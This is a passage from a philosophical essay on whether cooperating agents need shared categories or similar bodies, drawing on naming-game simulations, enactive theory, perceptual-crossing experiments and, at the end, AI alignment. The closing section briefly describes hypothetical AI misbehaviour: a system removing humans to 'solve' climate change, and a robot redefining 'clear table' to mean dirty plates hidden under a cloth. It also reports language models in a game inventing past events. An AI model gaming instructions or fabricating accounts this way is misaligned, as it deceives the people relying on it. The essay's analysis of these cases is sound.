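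Steels and Belpaeme argue that agents that learned their categories first and their words afterwards couldn't communicate, because their categories would be too different by then. If so, a mismatch of categories can prevent cooperation in this task, as defenders of the same-categories reading would expect. The hearer has to choose between objects in a scene, as B had to pick the red item out of two, so a word helps only if the hearer's category picks out the same object as the speaker's. But the successful agents started with no categories and acquired similar enough ones by trying to communicate.

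In a population of five, Steels and Belpaeme regularly replaced an agent with one that had no words or categories. The newcomers failed at first but soon caught up, and the population kept communicating well unless replacements came too quickly. They call the mutual influence of naming and categorising "structural coupling", citing Maturana and Varela, although they apply the term to two processes within the agents as well as to what happens between agents.

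Several commentators doubted how much we can learn about people from the simulations. Jameson, in *Sharing perceptually grounded categories in uniform and nonuniform populations*, objects that they leave out much of the variation in how humans perceive colour. David Bimler, in a commentary printed with Steels and Belpaeme's article, cites a study in which colour-blind people knew that red and green are distinct and even opposite categories, but judged red and green samples to be the most similar. They had apparently learned how the categories relate from other people rather than from their own vision. This is evidence against the idea that people need similar senses to share a system of colour words, but it also shows that they can share the words and still group the samples differently.

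Harnad (2005), in *Language and the game of life*, objects instead that colours are unrepresentative of categories in general. He thinks language evolved because it lets us learn categories through instruction instead of trial and error. If a friend tells you that mushrooms with white gills may be poisonous, you learn a category without tasting anything, but you must already know what "white" and "gills" mean. The guessing game shows how agents can acquire the first shared categories that instruction depends on.

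### A listener that can refuse a name

Tadahiro Taniguchi, a Japanese roboticist, and his colleagues study *symbol emergence systems*, in which agents form internal representations from their own experience and develop shared signs by communicating. The signs then influence how each agent categorises things. Taniguchi, Nagai and colleagues (2015), in *Symbol Emergence in Robotics*, stress that an individual's representations are distinct from the symbol system of its society. Taniguchi, Ugur and colleagues (2018), in *Symbol Emergence in Cognitive Developmental Systems*, adopt the philosopher Charles Peirce's account, in which a symbol involves a sign, an object and an *interpretant*, the effect of the sign on whoever perceives it. The interpretant can vary from person to person, so on this account a shared word doesn't guarantee a shared understanding.

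*On Parallelism in Music and Language* (Taniguchi, 2023), the published version of a 2021 talk, describes how two agents can settle on a common sign when neither can observe the other's internal state. The method is called the *Metropolis-Hastings naming game*, after a standard statistical method for drawing samples from a probability distribution. Both agents observe the same object, and each puts it into one of its own categories. The speaker proposes a name that suits its category. The listener already has a name for the object, and compares the two names using only what it has learned itself. It accepts the proposal with probability min(1, *p*/*q*), where *p* is the probability of the listener's category under the proposed name and *q* is the probability of that category under the current name. The agents then swap roles, and each keeps revising what it associates with the names.

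A listener therefore always accepts a name that suits its category at least as well as the current one. If *p* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.6, the new name suits the category half as well, so the listener accepts it half the time. Sometimes accepting a worse name keeps the pair from getting stuck with names that suit only one of them.

Suppose the listener calls the object "ki", the speaker prefers "bo", and the two names were equally common beforehand. The speaker's category has a probability of 0.8 under "bo" and 0.2 under "ki", while the listener's has a probability of 0.3 under "bo" and 0.6 under "ki". An observer who could see inside both agents would weight each name by the product of their probabilities, which is 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.24 for "bo" and 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for "ki". The observer would therefore want the pair to use "bo" two-thirds of the time.

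The game gives the same result without the observer. The speaker proposes names in proportion to its own probabilities. When the current name is "ki", it proposes "bo" 80% of the time and the listener accepts half of those proposals, so the chance of switching to "bo" in a round is 0.4. When the current name is "bo", the speaker proposes "ki" 20% of the time and the listener always accepts, so the chance of switching back is 0.2. Because a switch to "bo" is twice as likely as a switch back, the listener uses "bo" two-thirds of the time in the long run.

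This works for other numbers too. Let *s* be the speaker's probability for its category under a name and *l* the listener's. The statistical method multiplies the ratio of the two names' weights by a correction for how often the speaker proposes each name:

(*s*_new × *l*_new) / (*s*_old × *l*_old) × (*s*_old / *s*_new) = *l*_new / *l*_old = *p*/*q*

The speaker's probabilities cancel out because they have already determined which names it proposes, so the listener doesn't need to know them. Only a name passes between the agents. Taniguchi calls this decentralised inference, because the agents jointly reach a result that would otherwise require access to both agents' data.

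The rule doesn't require the agents to have the same categories or sensors. Yoshinobu Hagiwara, Taniguchi and colleagues tested this in "Multiagent Multimodal Categorization for Symbol Emergence" (2022), with two agents that had different senses. The agents formed a shared set of names, and communication improved an agent's own categories even when that agent lacked some of the senses. An agent could also use its partner's name for an object to infer sensory information it couldn't observe. This goes further than A and B's sorting task, where the buzz changed what B did but not how B grouped things by touch.

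The game requires both agents to know which object they are naming. If one is looking at a cup and the other at a spoon, the listener will calculate *p* and *q* for the wrong object, and no acceptance rule can correct this error.

### Networks with different architectures

More recent experiments use neural networks that have learned to process images before they communicate. Matéo Mahaut, Francesca Franzon, Roberto Dessì and Marco Baroni described one in "Referential Communication in Heterogeneous Communities of Pre-Trained Visual Deep Networks" (2023). They took image networks with different architectures and training methods and, without changing them, attached small modules that could learn to send and interpret messages. One network received a target image and sent a message, and another had to use the message to pick the target from a set of candidates.

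The networks developed a common protocol, which they could use to some extent for kinds of object that hadn't come up in the game. A network from outside the community also learned the protocol easily. Unlike Steels and Belpaeme's newcomers, these networks could already recognise objects, so the newcomer only had to learn to connect the other networks' messages to what it could already distinguish.

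The result is evidence against the view that partners need the same internal design. It is less clearly evidence against the same-categories reading, because most of the networks had learned from the same large collection of photographs and may have come to group images in similar ways. Success at the game doesn't show whether they did, though researchers have several measures of this kind of similarity. Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi (2023), in *Models of symbol emergence in communication*, describe earlier image networks that tended to develop vocabularies fitted to a particular game, so a protocol can work without expressing categories that we would recognise.

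In "Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations" (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli had language-model agents play a naming game in populations of up to 200. Randomly paired agents each picked a name from a list and gained if their names matched. The agents remembered only their own recent games, but the whole population settled on one name. Some populations consistently favoured a particular name even though individual agents had shown no preference for it. The names didn't refer to anything, and the agents in a population were copies of the same model, so the results are evidence about how conventions spread, not about whether unlike agents can link their categories.

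### What the designers supplied

None of these agents had to work out that they were playing a game. Steels and colleagues say that agents need shared goals and a willingness to cooperate, and acknowledge programming both in. They also scripted when each agent would speak, listen and point, and made the agents recognise each other's words perfectly. To make a new word's meaning easier to guess, they had all the agents prefer the differences that stood out most in a scene.

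Willingness to communicate may be hard to learn. Lőrincz, Gyenes and colleagues, in *Mind model seems necessary for the emergence of communication*, argue that language games assume agents have already agreed to coordinate their actions. In their model, a speaker observes one of two equally likely states and sends signal X, sends signal Y, or stays silent. A listener either pays attention to the signal or ignores it, then guesses the state. Both gain 1 if the guess is right and lose 1 if it is wrong, but speaking and listening each carry a penalty.

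Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the probabilities that the speaker sends X in state 1 and state 2, and let *q*ₓ and *q*ᵧ be the probabilities that the listener guesses state 1 after X and after Y. Communicating raises each agent's expected payoff by (*p*₁ − *p*₂)(*q*ₓ − *q*ᵧ), before subtracting any penalty for signalling. With a perfect code this gain is 1. But in the experiments all four probabilities started between 0.4 and 0.6, so the gain was at first no more than 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If the penalty is 0.1 for each agent, both lose by communicating at this stage, and they may learn to stop before finding a code that would benefit both.

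In the simulations, agents that took no account of each other succeeded less often as costs rose. Agents that could observe each other's rewards and estimate each other's behaviour usually succeeded even when costs were high. But when both tried to anticipate how the other would respond to them, they succeeded only about half the time, presumably because each chose a code and expected the other to follow. Lőrincz and colleagues point out that the problem goes away if one agent keeps its behaviour fixed, since the other can then learn from it.

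This demanding requirement concerns the agents' motives, not their categories. In Lőrincz and colleagues' model, both agents already distinguish the same two states and the same two signals but can still fail to cooperate, so sharing the relevant distinctions is not enough for cooperation.

Some models assume that partners are alike. Zubek and colleagues describe one in which a speaker chooses its words by predicting how it would understand them itself. This works well if the listener is similar, but could mislead a speaker whose partner has quite different categories. Another model doesn't require this assumption, because each agent learns a separate model of its partner.

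Zubek and colleagues make the more basic criticism that most of this research treats meaning as a mapping between signals and things, and communication as description, when people also use language to influence what others do and to coordinate over time. Drawing partly on enactive theories, they want modellers to pay more attention to embodied interaction. An enactivist could add that the agents have no needs, so the coloured chips don't matter to them, and that only the designers have a purpose in the game.

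These experiments can't show whether cooperating agents must have similar needs, because the agents have none. They count against a similar-body reading that requires similar sensors or internal organisation, at least when agents coordinate their actions towards one outcome. The experiments in which agents developed their categories together also count against the same-categories reading, although those agents needed similar categories in the end.

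The experiments are consistent with the workable-mapping reading, and they show that agents can establish the mapping themselves if they can single out an object before they have a name for it. In the Talking Heads experiment, the agents did this by pointing. When someone accidentally moved the cameras, the agents no longer pointed accurately, so they received false feedback and their vocabulary broke down. Steels and colleagues also describe earlier simulations in which they deliberately varied the accuracy of pointing. The agents formed no common vocabulary while pointing was very unreliable, but they formed one when it improved. When the researchers made pointing unreliable again, the agents kept communicating successfully with the words they had.

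## Enactive accounts of cooperation, 2007 onward

In the robot experiments, designers decided when each agent would speak, listen and point. People mostly settle such things between themselves as they go along. Since 2007, some enactivists have argued that settling them this way can change what is significant for the people involved. If they are right, cooperating agents could come to divide the world into the same significant parts even if they didn't at the start.

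### Participatory sense-making

*Participatory Sense-Making* (De Jaegher and Di Paolo, 2007) uses the example of two people walking toward each other in a narrow corridor to show that an interaction can become autonomous for a short time. Both step to the same side, which leaves them face to face and makes them sidestep again. Both are trying to end the encounter, but their efforts prolong it until one of them does something else, such as inviting the other to go first.

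De Jaegher and Di Paolo define a social interaction as an encounter in which at least two autonomous agents regulate how they affect each other, so that the encounter sustains itself for a while. The agents must also remain autonomous, though the interaction may widen or narrow what they can do. People who warm each other at a crowded bus stop aren't interacting in this sense, because nobody regulates the flow of heat. People who bump into each other in the street start to interact only when at least one of them responds to the collision. If one dancer gave up all control and let her partner carry her around, the interaction would end.

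De Jaegher and Di Paolo hold that people make sense of things by moving, and they count speech as movement. People who coordinate their movements can therefore also coordinate their sense-making, which De Jaegher and Di Paolo call *participatory sense-making*. It comes in degrees. At the low end, the interaction only affects what each person makes of the situation. For example, someone on a slow video link calls a presentation "pretty good", hears no answer, and adds "If you're into that kind of work". The other person, who may have liked the presentation, then gives only lukewarm agreement. The delay alone can lower both people's opinion of the presentation, although neither intended it.

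Further up the scale, one person draws another into something the first person cares about. A mother tells her baby "I'm gonna getcha" again and again, waiting a little longer each time, and the baby gets more and more excited. At the top, people create a meaning together. In a game of charades, a player miming the film title *Rear Window* draws a square in the air, and his team-mates guess "box" and "picture". He changes the gesture in response to their guesses until he is pushing open an imaginary window and looking out, and someone guesses correctly. The group could later use the same gesture for *A Room with a View*.

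The charades players already knew what a window was, so they acquired a new sign for an old category. Their case is no better evidence for new categories than that of the partners who settled on calling a shoe "the loafer". The baby is a better example, because "I'm gonna getcha" presumably had no significance for the baby until the mother made a game of it.

### Finding another person by touch

In ordinary conversation, it is hard to separate what the interaction contributes from what each person contributes. Auvray, Lenay and Stewart (2009), in *Perceptual interactions in a minimalist virtual environment*, tried to do so by studying a very simple encounter, in an experiment that researchers now call *perceptual crossing*. Two blindfolded people sit in separate rooms, and each uses a computer mouse to move a small sensor along a 600-pixel line whose ends join to form a loop. Whenever the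 sensor touches something, pins press against a finger of the person's free hand. The pins are either up or down, so everything the sensor touches feels the same.

Each person can meet three objects:

- the partner's sensor, in which case both people feel the contact
- a fixed object, which the partner can't feel
- a lure that copies all the partner's movements from 50 pixels away, without the partner feeling anything when someone touches it

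Ten pairs took part, and their task was to click whenever they thought they had met their partner. Lenay and Stewart (2012), in *Minimalist approach to perceptual interactions*, give these results:

| | Partner | Moving lure | Fixed object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all touches | 52% | 15% | 33% |
| Share of all clicks | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Ratio of clicks to touches | 1.26 | 1.51 | 0.33 |

A touch from the lure was at least as likely to lead to a click as a touch from the partner. The partner accounted for 78% of touches from moving things, but only 74% of clicks on them. About two-thirds of all clicks were correct, but this doesn't show that people recognised their partners, because they would have done just as well by clicking at random whenever they felt something moving.

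Participants clicked on their partners more often because they met them more often. When people felt something, they usually turned back to feel it again. Suppose Anna's sensor crosses Ben's. Both of them feel it and turn back, so they soon cross again. If Anna crosses Ben's lure instead, she turns back, but Ben has felt nothing, so he carries on and takes the lure with him. Contact between two people who are looking for each other therefore tends to last longer than contact with a lure, even if neither person knows this.

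The individuals also contributed, since they could tell moving things from fixed ones and both had to keep searching. Researchers disagree about what to call the interaction's contribution. In her lecture slides *Life and social cognition*, De Jaegher says that an interaction can be the setting for someone's understanding of another person, make it possible, or be part of it, and she gives perceptual crossing as an example of the last. In *Joint Perception of a Shared Object*, Deschamps, Lenay and colleagues (2016) describe the opposing view, that the interaction only affects what people get to judge, while each person still makes the judgement alone. Similarly, someone who draws from a bag of mostly red balls will mostly draw red ones, but that doesn't make the bag part of how the person recognises red.

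The experiment bears on cooperation whichever side is right. The two people had complementary goals and found each other, although they couldn't tell partner from lure by touch. Neither could apply the category that seems most relevant to the task, so sharing it can't explain their success.

### Asking pairs to help each other

Froese, Iizuka and Ikegami (2014), in *Embodied social interaction constitutes social cognition in pairs of humans*, turned the task into a team game. They told 17 pairs to help each other and ranked the teams by score. Each pair had 15 one-minute trials, and each player could click only once per trial. Players didn't find out during the experiment whether their clicks were correct.

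The median player's clicks were 92% accurate. Players were nearly twice as likely to click after contact with their partner (1.17%) as after contact with the lure (0.65%), and almost six times as likely as after contact with the fixed object (0.20%). The partner accounted for 85% of contacts with moving things and 91% of clicks on them. Frequent contact with the partner therefore still explains most of the players' success, but players also seem to have had some ability to tell the partner from the lure.

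Both players clicked correctly in 131 trials, and only one did in 76. Players took turns at moving and keeping still more often before these joint successes. They also reported a clearer sense of the partner's presence, rating it 3.11 out of 4 on average, compared with 2.75 when only one player was right. But the average rating for wrong clicks was 2.89, so players could have a fairly clear impression of the partner when the partner wasn't there. One player clicked correctly 11 times out of 11 and reported no sense of the partner at all, which suggests that people can coordinate well in this task without sensing each other's presence.

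Froese and colleagues think the instruction to cooperate made the difference. It may have, but they also allowed only one click per trial, and no comparison group did the same trials without being told to cooperate.

Participants do not always meet their partner much more often than the lure. In *Sensitivity to Social Contingency in Adults with High-Functioning Autism* (2018), they met their partner 96 times on average, the lure 86 times and the fixed object 62 times. *The Feeling Is Mutual* (2020) reports, like the team experiment, that people sense the other person more clearly when both recognise each other, but not when only one recognises the other. According to *Dancing together in virtual space* (2025), several studies have now shown that people can reliably identify their partners.

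Deschamps and colleagues used a similar line to study how two people find out that they have an object in common. Each member of 12 pairs could feel two fixed objects, but the partner could feel only one of them, and they had to work out which. They clicked on the shared object more than anywhere else, even when it felt exactly like the other object and like the partner. They also met more often near the shared object and stopped there together for longer. The experimenters let both people feel this object, so the interaction didn't create it or the ability to detect it, but the pairs had to interact to learn that they shared it.

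### The crowded bus and the baby

Fantasia, De Jaegher and Fasulo (2014), in *We can work it out*, apply these ideas to cooperation. Like Butterfill, they object that theories such as Bratman's make it hard to see how children start to cooperate. But they think even Butterfill's account may require too much of young children, who would have to represent the goals of actions. They propose that cooperation is a property of the interaction as well as an attitude of the people in it.

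When someone gets on a crowded bus, the passengers shift their feet and turn their shoulders, and the newcomer adjusts to the space they leave, all without anyone suggesting a plan. Fantasia and colleagues argue that the passengers "roll into" cooperation, and that their common goal of sharing a small space emerges smoothly from what they do.

The example shows convincingly that people can cooperate without first agreeing on a goal. It is less clear that a common goal emerges, because each passenger may want only to avoid being squashed. That would still be enough for the second grade of cooperation, coordinated action towards one outcome, as with the commuters who steer round one another in Salomone-Sehr's station.

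The infant evidence comes from babies being picked up, an everyday routine in which the adult does most of the work but the baby helps. In "Anticipatory Adjustments to Being Picked Up in Infancy" (2013), Vasudevi Reddy, Gabriela Markova and Sebastian Wallot found that three-month-olds widened or raised their arms and stiffened or tucked up their legs as their mothers' arms approached, before the mothers touched them. Fantasia and colleagues add that when an adult starts a pick-up but doesn't complete it, babies relax their bodies and stop taking part.

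The baby's movements fit the mother's and make the lift easier, which again is enough for the second grade. This holds even though the baby may merely have learned what usually follows when a pair of arms approaches, as a dog learns what follows when keys jingle. The evidence doesn't establish that the baby represents the lift as a goal, let alone as a goal that the mother has too.

Fantasia and colleagues also describe two autistic children who answered their tutors' questions with cards. A close analysis of the timing showed that the children tapped the cards just before answering, so the tapping, which had seemed to have no purpose, worked as a sign that an answer was coming. A test that scored only prompt answers would have missed this contribution.

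### Precondition or result

On this account, cooperation can produce common significance, which conflicts with the same-categories reading. The approaching arms presumably become a sign of being lifted because the mother has lifted the baby many times, so the two would have begun cooperating before the baby learned the sign.

A defender of the same-categories reading can reply that the agents must have shared something from the start. Bus passengers can all tell an empty space from an occupied one, and even a very young baby responds to touch. De Jaegher and Di Paolo accept this kind of point. They note that strangers may share table manners because they grew up with the same norms, and that one person can draw another's attention to something only if the other is able to respond to it.

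But they deny that what people bring to an encounter settles what happens in it. They imagine two French people about to say goodbye in Britain. In France they would kiss on the cheek, but in Britain people in their position wouldn't. Their common habit doesn't tell them which custom to follow, so each has to find out from how the other leans or turns.

Enactivists differ in emphasis. In Maturana's 1970 account, one organism can orient another only if both can already interact with much the same things. Cannon also starts from similarity, arguing that the values of humans and AI systems will align if they are similar kinds of being. De Jaegher and Di Paolo start from the encounter and ask what it changes. These positions are compatible if agents need only be able to notice and respond to some of the same events beforehand, and develop more specific categories, such as "arms that are about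 to lift me", through the encounter. The positions conflict if the specific categories must come first, but the infant evidence counts against that.

### Do the partners need similar living bodies?

The autonomous agents in De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition of social interaction are self-sustaining systems, as in Thompson and Stapleton's account. Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007), in *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, add that a system cannot be autonomous if a designer has fully specified it and it can't regenerate itself by its own actions. Such a system can only follow the laws in its design, however adaptable it seems. An ordinary household robot would fail this test. Its owner could use it to clear the table but couldn't have a social interaction with it.

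This requires autonomy but not similar bodies. De Jaegher and Di Paolo say that their account isn't restricted to humans, and mention wolves that circle each other before they fight or back down. They write that we should expect coordination when systems have "broadly similar properties", but they are explaining why coordination often arises without any special mechanism. They don't claim that dissimilar systems can't coordinate. One of their examples is an adult and a child who stay together on a walk by adjusting steps of very different lengths.

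Babies provide some evidence against the idea that similar bodies matter most for cooperation. Two babies are more alike in size, strength and skill than a baby and its caregiver. Yet Fantasia and colleagues report research suggesting that babies coordinate well with caregivers long before they do so with other babies. They attribute this to the caregiver's greater experience, which makes the pair as a whole more competent.

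Simulated agents provide a test of whether the partners have to be alive. In "Sensitivity to Social Contingency or Stability of Interaction?" (2008), Di Paolo, Marieke Rohde and Hiroyuki Iizuka evolved simulated agents to do a version of the perceptual crossing task. These agents had no metabolism and nothing at stake, but they too found each other through the stability of mutual contact. Froese and colleagues used a model of this kind to predict that people would discriminate better if they had to coordinate with each other.

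An enactivist can answer that simulated agents only model an interaction, just as a computer model of a storm doesn't make anything wet. This is a reasonable point about significance, since finding the partner doesn't matter to a simulated agent. But the contact is stable because both agents turn back when they touch something, and that doesn't seem to require the contact to matter to anyone. The experiments are weaker evidence about dissimilar partners, because both people in each pair had the same kind of sensor and searched in much the same way.

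The enactive account requires agents to have living, or at least self-sustaining, bodies, but those bodies needn't be similar. This excludes ordinary robots by definition, though the perceptual crossing experiments don't show that a robot would be a worse partner.

### Arguments, fights and robberies

Fantasia and colleagues write that "every time we interact, we cooperate, in a basic sense". On this view, even the people in the corridor are cooperating as they try to stop cooperating. People who quarrel also cooperate, because a quarrel requires them to fit their contributions together.

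One objection is that "cooperation" then no longer distinguishes anything. Fantasia and colleagues reply that this is only the most basic layer of cooperation, and that researchers should ask which further layers are present in each case. They could add that De Jaegher and Di Paolo's definition of interaction excludes many things, such as body heat shared at a bus stop and a collision that nobody responds to.

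This reply shows that "cooperation" would still mean something, but the word would apply too broadly. A robber who demands a wallet is interacting with the victim. The victim has fewer options, but De Jaegher and Di Paolo think coercion remains social until it destroys a person's autonomy, so a robbery would count as basic cooperation. So would the clinch between the two boxers. "Coordination" is a better word for what these cases have in common, because it implies nothing about the participants' goals.

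How broadly we use the word "cooperation" affects the argument about categories. If every interaction counts as cooperation, the corridor example is enough to refute the claim that cooperation requires a common goal, but we learn nothing from this about people clearing a table together. The bus and pick-up examples are more useful because the participants' goals fit together. Fantasia and colleagues can give up the broad use of the word and keep their more interesting claim, that people who are merely interacting can come to cooperate without first deciding to.

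### Planning for things that are absent

The people in the corridor respond to each other from moment to moment, but people who plan a holiday have to consider a ferry they can't see and a hotel they may never visit. Di Paolo and colleagues themselves describe the critics' objection that enactive ideas may explain how an insect finds its way, but not how somebody plans a trip from Brighton to La Rochelle. In "Doing Without Representing?" (1994), the philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio argued that we have most reason to suppose a mind uses representations when it thinks about absent or merely possible things.

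Di Paolo and colleagues answer that it would be a mistake to assume that whatever enactivism can't yet explain requires the older kind of theory. They look to play instead. A child who treats a cardboard box as a boat changes what the box means without changing the box, and has to behave accordingly, for instance by not stepping into the "water". They suggest that people develop this ability to manipulate meanings, beginning with things that are present. They call their discussion speculative and don't claim to have explained all of human thought.

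Elena Cuffari, Di Paolo and De Jaegher gave a fuller reply in "From Participatory Sense-Making to Language: There and Back Again" (2015). They argue that every interaction involves a tension between what each participant is trying to do and what would keep the encounter going. People deal with this tension by regulating each other and the interaction, and language develops as a shared way of doing so. People can then use the same methods to regulate themselves. A child whose father says "wait" at the kerb may later say "wait" to herself when he isn't there. On this view, people first practise with others the skills they later use to plan alone, and there is no sharp division between simple coordination and higher thought. Di Paolo, Cuffari and De Jaegher developed the theory at length in the book *Linguistic Bodies* (2018).

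This is a plausible account of where the ability to plan comes from, but it doesn't fully answer Clark and Toribio. They could say that when the child tells herself to wait, something in her now represents an absent danger. An enactivist can insist that she is engaging in a practice, not consulting an inner picture. To settle the matter, the two sides would have to agree on a prediction that follows from the inner-picture account but not from the practice account.

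Planning also makes it harder to rely on interaction to produce common categories. Suppose two friends agree over dinner to take a morning ferry, and one of them books it alone the next day. The only sailings leave at 5:30 and 11:50. If she phones her friend, they can decide together what counts as morning. If she books without reaching him, whether the ferry suits them both depends on how closely their ideas of a morning ferry already match.

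## The claim applied to artificial intelligence, 2021 to 2026

If you leave an AI system to book a morning ferry, you depend on its idea of a morning, as the traveller depended on a friend's. Some writers on AI have concluded that a system must resemble people, or at least share a world with them, before people can rely on it. They mean different kinds of resemblance, and not all of them are writing about cooperation.

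### Making the same things relevant

Cannon uses the story of King Midas, which he takes from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, to show what can go wrong when somebody gives an AI system a goal. Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and his food turned to gold too. Similarly, a system told to solve climate change might find that getting rid of humans would solve the problem as stated, ignoring what any person would consider relevant.

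Russell's remedy is a machine that is uncertain about what people want and learns it from their behaviour. It would ask permission when in doubt and allow people to switch it off. Cannon accepts that this may make the machine safer, but objects that it would not necessarily understand people's concerns better. He thinks most work on value alignment shares this limit because it treats intelligence as skill at solving problems and leaves someone else to define the problem. Organisms define their own problems because they have to keep themselves alive.

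His first argument is short:

1. What an entity values is a function of what is relevant to it.
2. What is relevant to it is a function of the kind of being it is.
3. So what it values is a function of the kind of being it is.

His second argument adds the premise that similar kinds of being will share values, and concludes that AI systems and humans will do so if they are similar in kind. He therefore recommends making AI as "ontologically similar" to humans as possible, which means giving it the same basic conditions of existence. As a first suggestion, he lists a body that places it somewhere, natural and social surroundings, tools that extend what it can do, and a precarious life that it has to maintain.

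The added premise is the weak point. A function must give the same result for the same input, but it can give very different results for similar inputs. Two sisters may be alike in nearly every way, but if one develops a nut allergy, a bowl of nuts becomes a danger to her while remaining a snack to the other. We would therefore need to know which similarities matter, and Cannon's list is too general to identify them. It doesn't distinguish a wolf from a shepherd, since both have bodies, surroundings and lives to maintain, and sheep are relevant to both.

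The argument is also about shared values. To reach the claim that cooperation requires similar beings, it needs two more premises: that agents can cooperate only if their values align, and that only similar beings can have aligned values. Cannon doesn't defend either premise, and cases such as the rival legislators count against the first.

### Low and high bandwidth

Cannon places approaches to alignment on a spectrum from low to high bandwidth. At the low end, AI reasons as people do but is still a machine, and people specify its values. At the high end, AI is a similar kind of being to people and arrives at its values itself. He regards the two approaches as compatible. He expects that with high bandwidth, AI and people would tend to see the same problems, though not necessarily choose the same solutions.

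The household robot's blue tray is a low-bandwidth arrangement, and so is a more sophisticated program that estimates which objects the owner wants to keep. A high-bandwidth robot would have things of its own to lose, and might see for itself why someone would keep a cracked cup. It might also get tired or refuse to do the dishes. Cannon acknowledges that AI is useful partly as a tireless machine and would lose such advantages as it became more like us. Animal partnerships involve a similar trade-off, since much of their value comes from differences between the partners.

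*Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* separates the question of whether a system can evaluate its own behaviour from the question of whether it sets its own standards of success. The spectrum combines them. A program that learns from labelled examples does neither, since people supply both the labels and the standard. Most people would like a robot to notice that it has stacked the plates badly, but they have less reason to want it to decide for itself what counts as badly stacked. High-bandwidth alignment would give them a robot that does both.

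### Guessing what another agent is after

*On the Computation of Meaning, Language Models and Incomprehensible Horrors* (Bennett, 2023) gives a formal model of enactive cognition and uses it to derive conditions for communication. The model starts from facts that can be true or false of a state of the world. An organism's *vocabulary* is a finite set of such facts, fixed by its body and immediate surroundings. A *statement* is any set of facts from the vocabulary that can be true together, and its *extension* contains every statement that includes all of its facts. Removing facts from a statement therefore enlarges its extension.

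A *task* consists of some situations, the correct decisions in those situations, and the *models*, the statements that pick out exactly the correct decisions. Bennett treats goals as tasks. Besides its vocabulary, an organism has experiences, symbols it can derive from them, feelings, and preferences that arise from those feelings.

Suppose the robot's vocabulary contains just four facts: the item is a gift, the item is cracked, the robot leaves the item, and the robot takes it away. The last two can't both be true, so there are 12 possible statements. The robot reaches for the cracked cup, which was a gift, and its owner stops it. In Bennett's terms she has *affected* the robot, because it makes a different decision from the one it would otherwise have made. It now has to infer what she is trying to achieve. These are some of the goals that fit the episode:

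| Possible goal | Correct decisions | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Leave cracked gifts | {gift, cracked, leave} | 1 |
| Leave gifts | {gift, leave}, {gift, cracked, leave} | 2 |
| Leave cracked things | {cracked, leave}, {gift, cracked, leave} | 2 |
| Leave everything | {leave}, {gift, leave}, {cracked, leave}, {gift, cracked, leave} | 4 |

Bennett calls the number of correct decisions a goal's *weakness*, and holds that without other evidence the weakest goal, the one with the most correct decisions, is the most likely. On that basis alone, an organism would infer the goal "leave everything", and the table would never get cleared. But an organism also assumes that others want roughly what it would want in their place, so it considers only the goals it most prefers itself and chooses the weakest of those.

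A dinner guest who saw the episode might care most about protecting gifts and conclude that the owner wants gifts left alone. If the robot's strongest preference is to avoid cracked china, because it damages its gripper, the robot will conclude that she wants cracked things left alone. Both conclusions fit what happened. The next evening, an undamaged glass swan, also a gift, is on the table. The guest would leave it, but the robot takes it away.

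The robot could also go wrong because its vocabulary didn't include "gift", in which case it couldn't consider the right goal. Bennett allows for this when he says that an organism may be incapable of representing another's intent. Adding the missing category would fix this failure, as the same-categories reading suggests, but not the first one, in which the robot already has the category and guesses wrongly because of its preferences.

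### How much likeness communication needs

Bennett's account of communication draws on the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that speakers mean something when they intend their listeners to believe it by recognising that intention. Bennett describes how two organisms might come to communicate in this way. Each first infers the other's intentions to protect its own interests, then tries to manipulate the other. Each also learns to allow for how its own intentions look to the other. If they keep meeting, honesty may then benefit them both.

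He lists five conditions for comprehending meaning. The organisms must be able to affect each other, have similar feelings, and have experiences similar enough to give them roughly equivalent symbols. They must also have similar preferences, so that each infers the other's intent correctly, and be "reasonably performant", meaning about as rational as natural selection requires.

This comes closer to the similar-body reading than anything in Maturana. But Bennett requires similar feelings, not similar bodies, and he thinks reward functions could simulate feelings, although it would be hard to get human-like behaviour that way. His conditions apply to comprehending meaning, which much cooperation doesn't involve. He also expects repeated cooperation to favour symbols that work in similar ways for everyone in a population, so some of the similarity comes from interacting.

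The condition about preferences depends on the method of inference. The robot guessed wrong because it used its own preferences in place of its owner's. A robot that kept a separate estimate of her preferences could have guessed correctly, even if it cared little about gifts itself. Russell proposes building machines of roughly this kind.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, in "Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents" (2018), show that the same behaviour fits many combinations of preferences and irrationality, and that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't single out the right one. Someone who keeps a cracked cup may treasure it, or may just be bad at throwing things away. To tell which, an observer has to assume something about people, and human observers already have suitable assumptions. Being similar to people is a convenient way to get these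 assumptions, but a designer can also build them into a robot, and the robot can ask the owner about the cup.

Bennett concluded in 2023 that language models mean nothing by their output because no feelings drive them, though he granted that people may still find it useful. He also argued that the models of the time learned needlessly complex representations. When he asked Bing Chat about a little-known person with several hobbies and professions, its answer described several people of that name living in the area. This mistake about identity, made by an early product, is weak evidence about feelings. In his doctoral thesis, *How to Build Conscious Machines* (2025), Bennett develops the idea that an organism must allow for how others see it into part of a theory of consciousness.

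### Words that point to the world

In *Semiotic Grounding as a Precondition for Safe and Cooperative AI*, the AI safety researcher David Manheim (2025) locates the difficulty in how words connect to things. Children first learn words for what is in front of them, such as "ball" or "dog", whereas a language model starts with text, including fiction and a lot of rubbish. A basic model has no way to check any of this text against the world.

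Manheim illustrates the consequences with transcripts of language models playing Mafia, a party game in which the villagers have to work out which players are secretly against them. In one game, the first player to comment proposed going over the previous day's events, although there had been no previous day, and the next player made some up. The villagers lost that game and the other two he describes.

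The players had no trouble with the game's categories, and presumably all knew what a villager and a day were. The second player even went along with the first one's mistake, so in a sense they agreed. But they lacked a correct record of what had happened. This is evidence that shared categories aren't enough for cooperation, but it has little bearing on whether they are necessary. The sample is also small, and Manheim admits that people find the game hard too.

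He also warns of *semantic slippage*. For a system that can change, changing what an instruction means may be easier than carrying it out. A robot told to keep the table clear might come to count the table as clear when a cloth covers the dirty plates. The owner's and the robot's categories could match at first and later diverge, even though the wording of the instruction stays the same. Any long partnership needs a reading that covers how a match lasts, and none of the three does.

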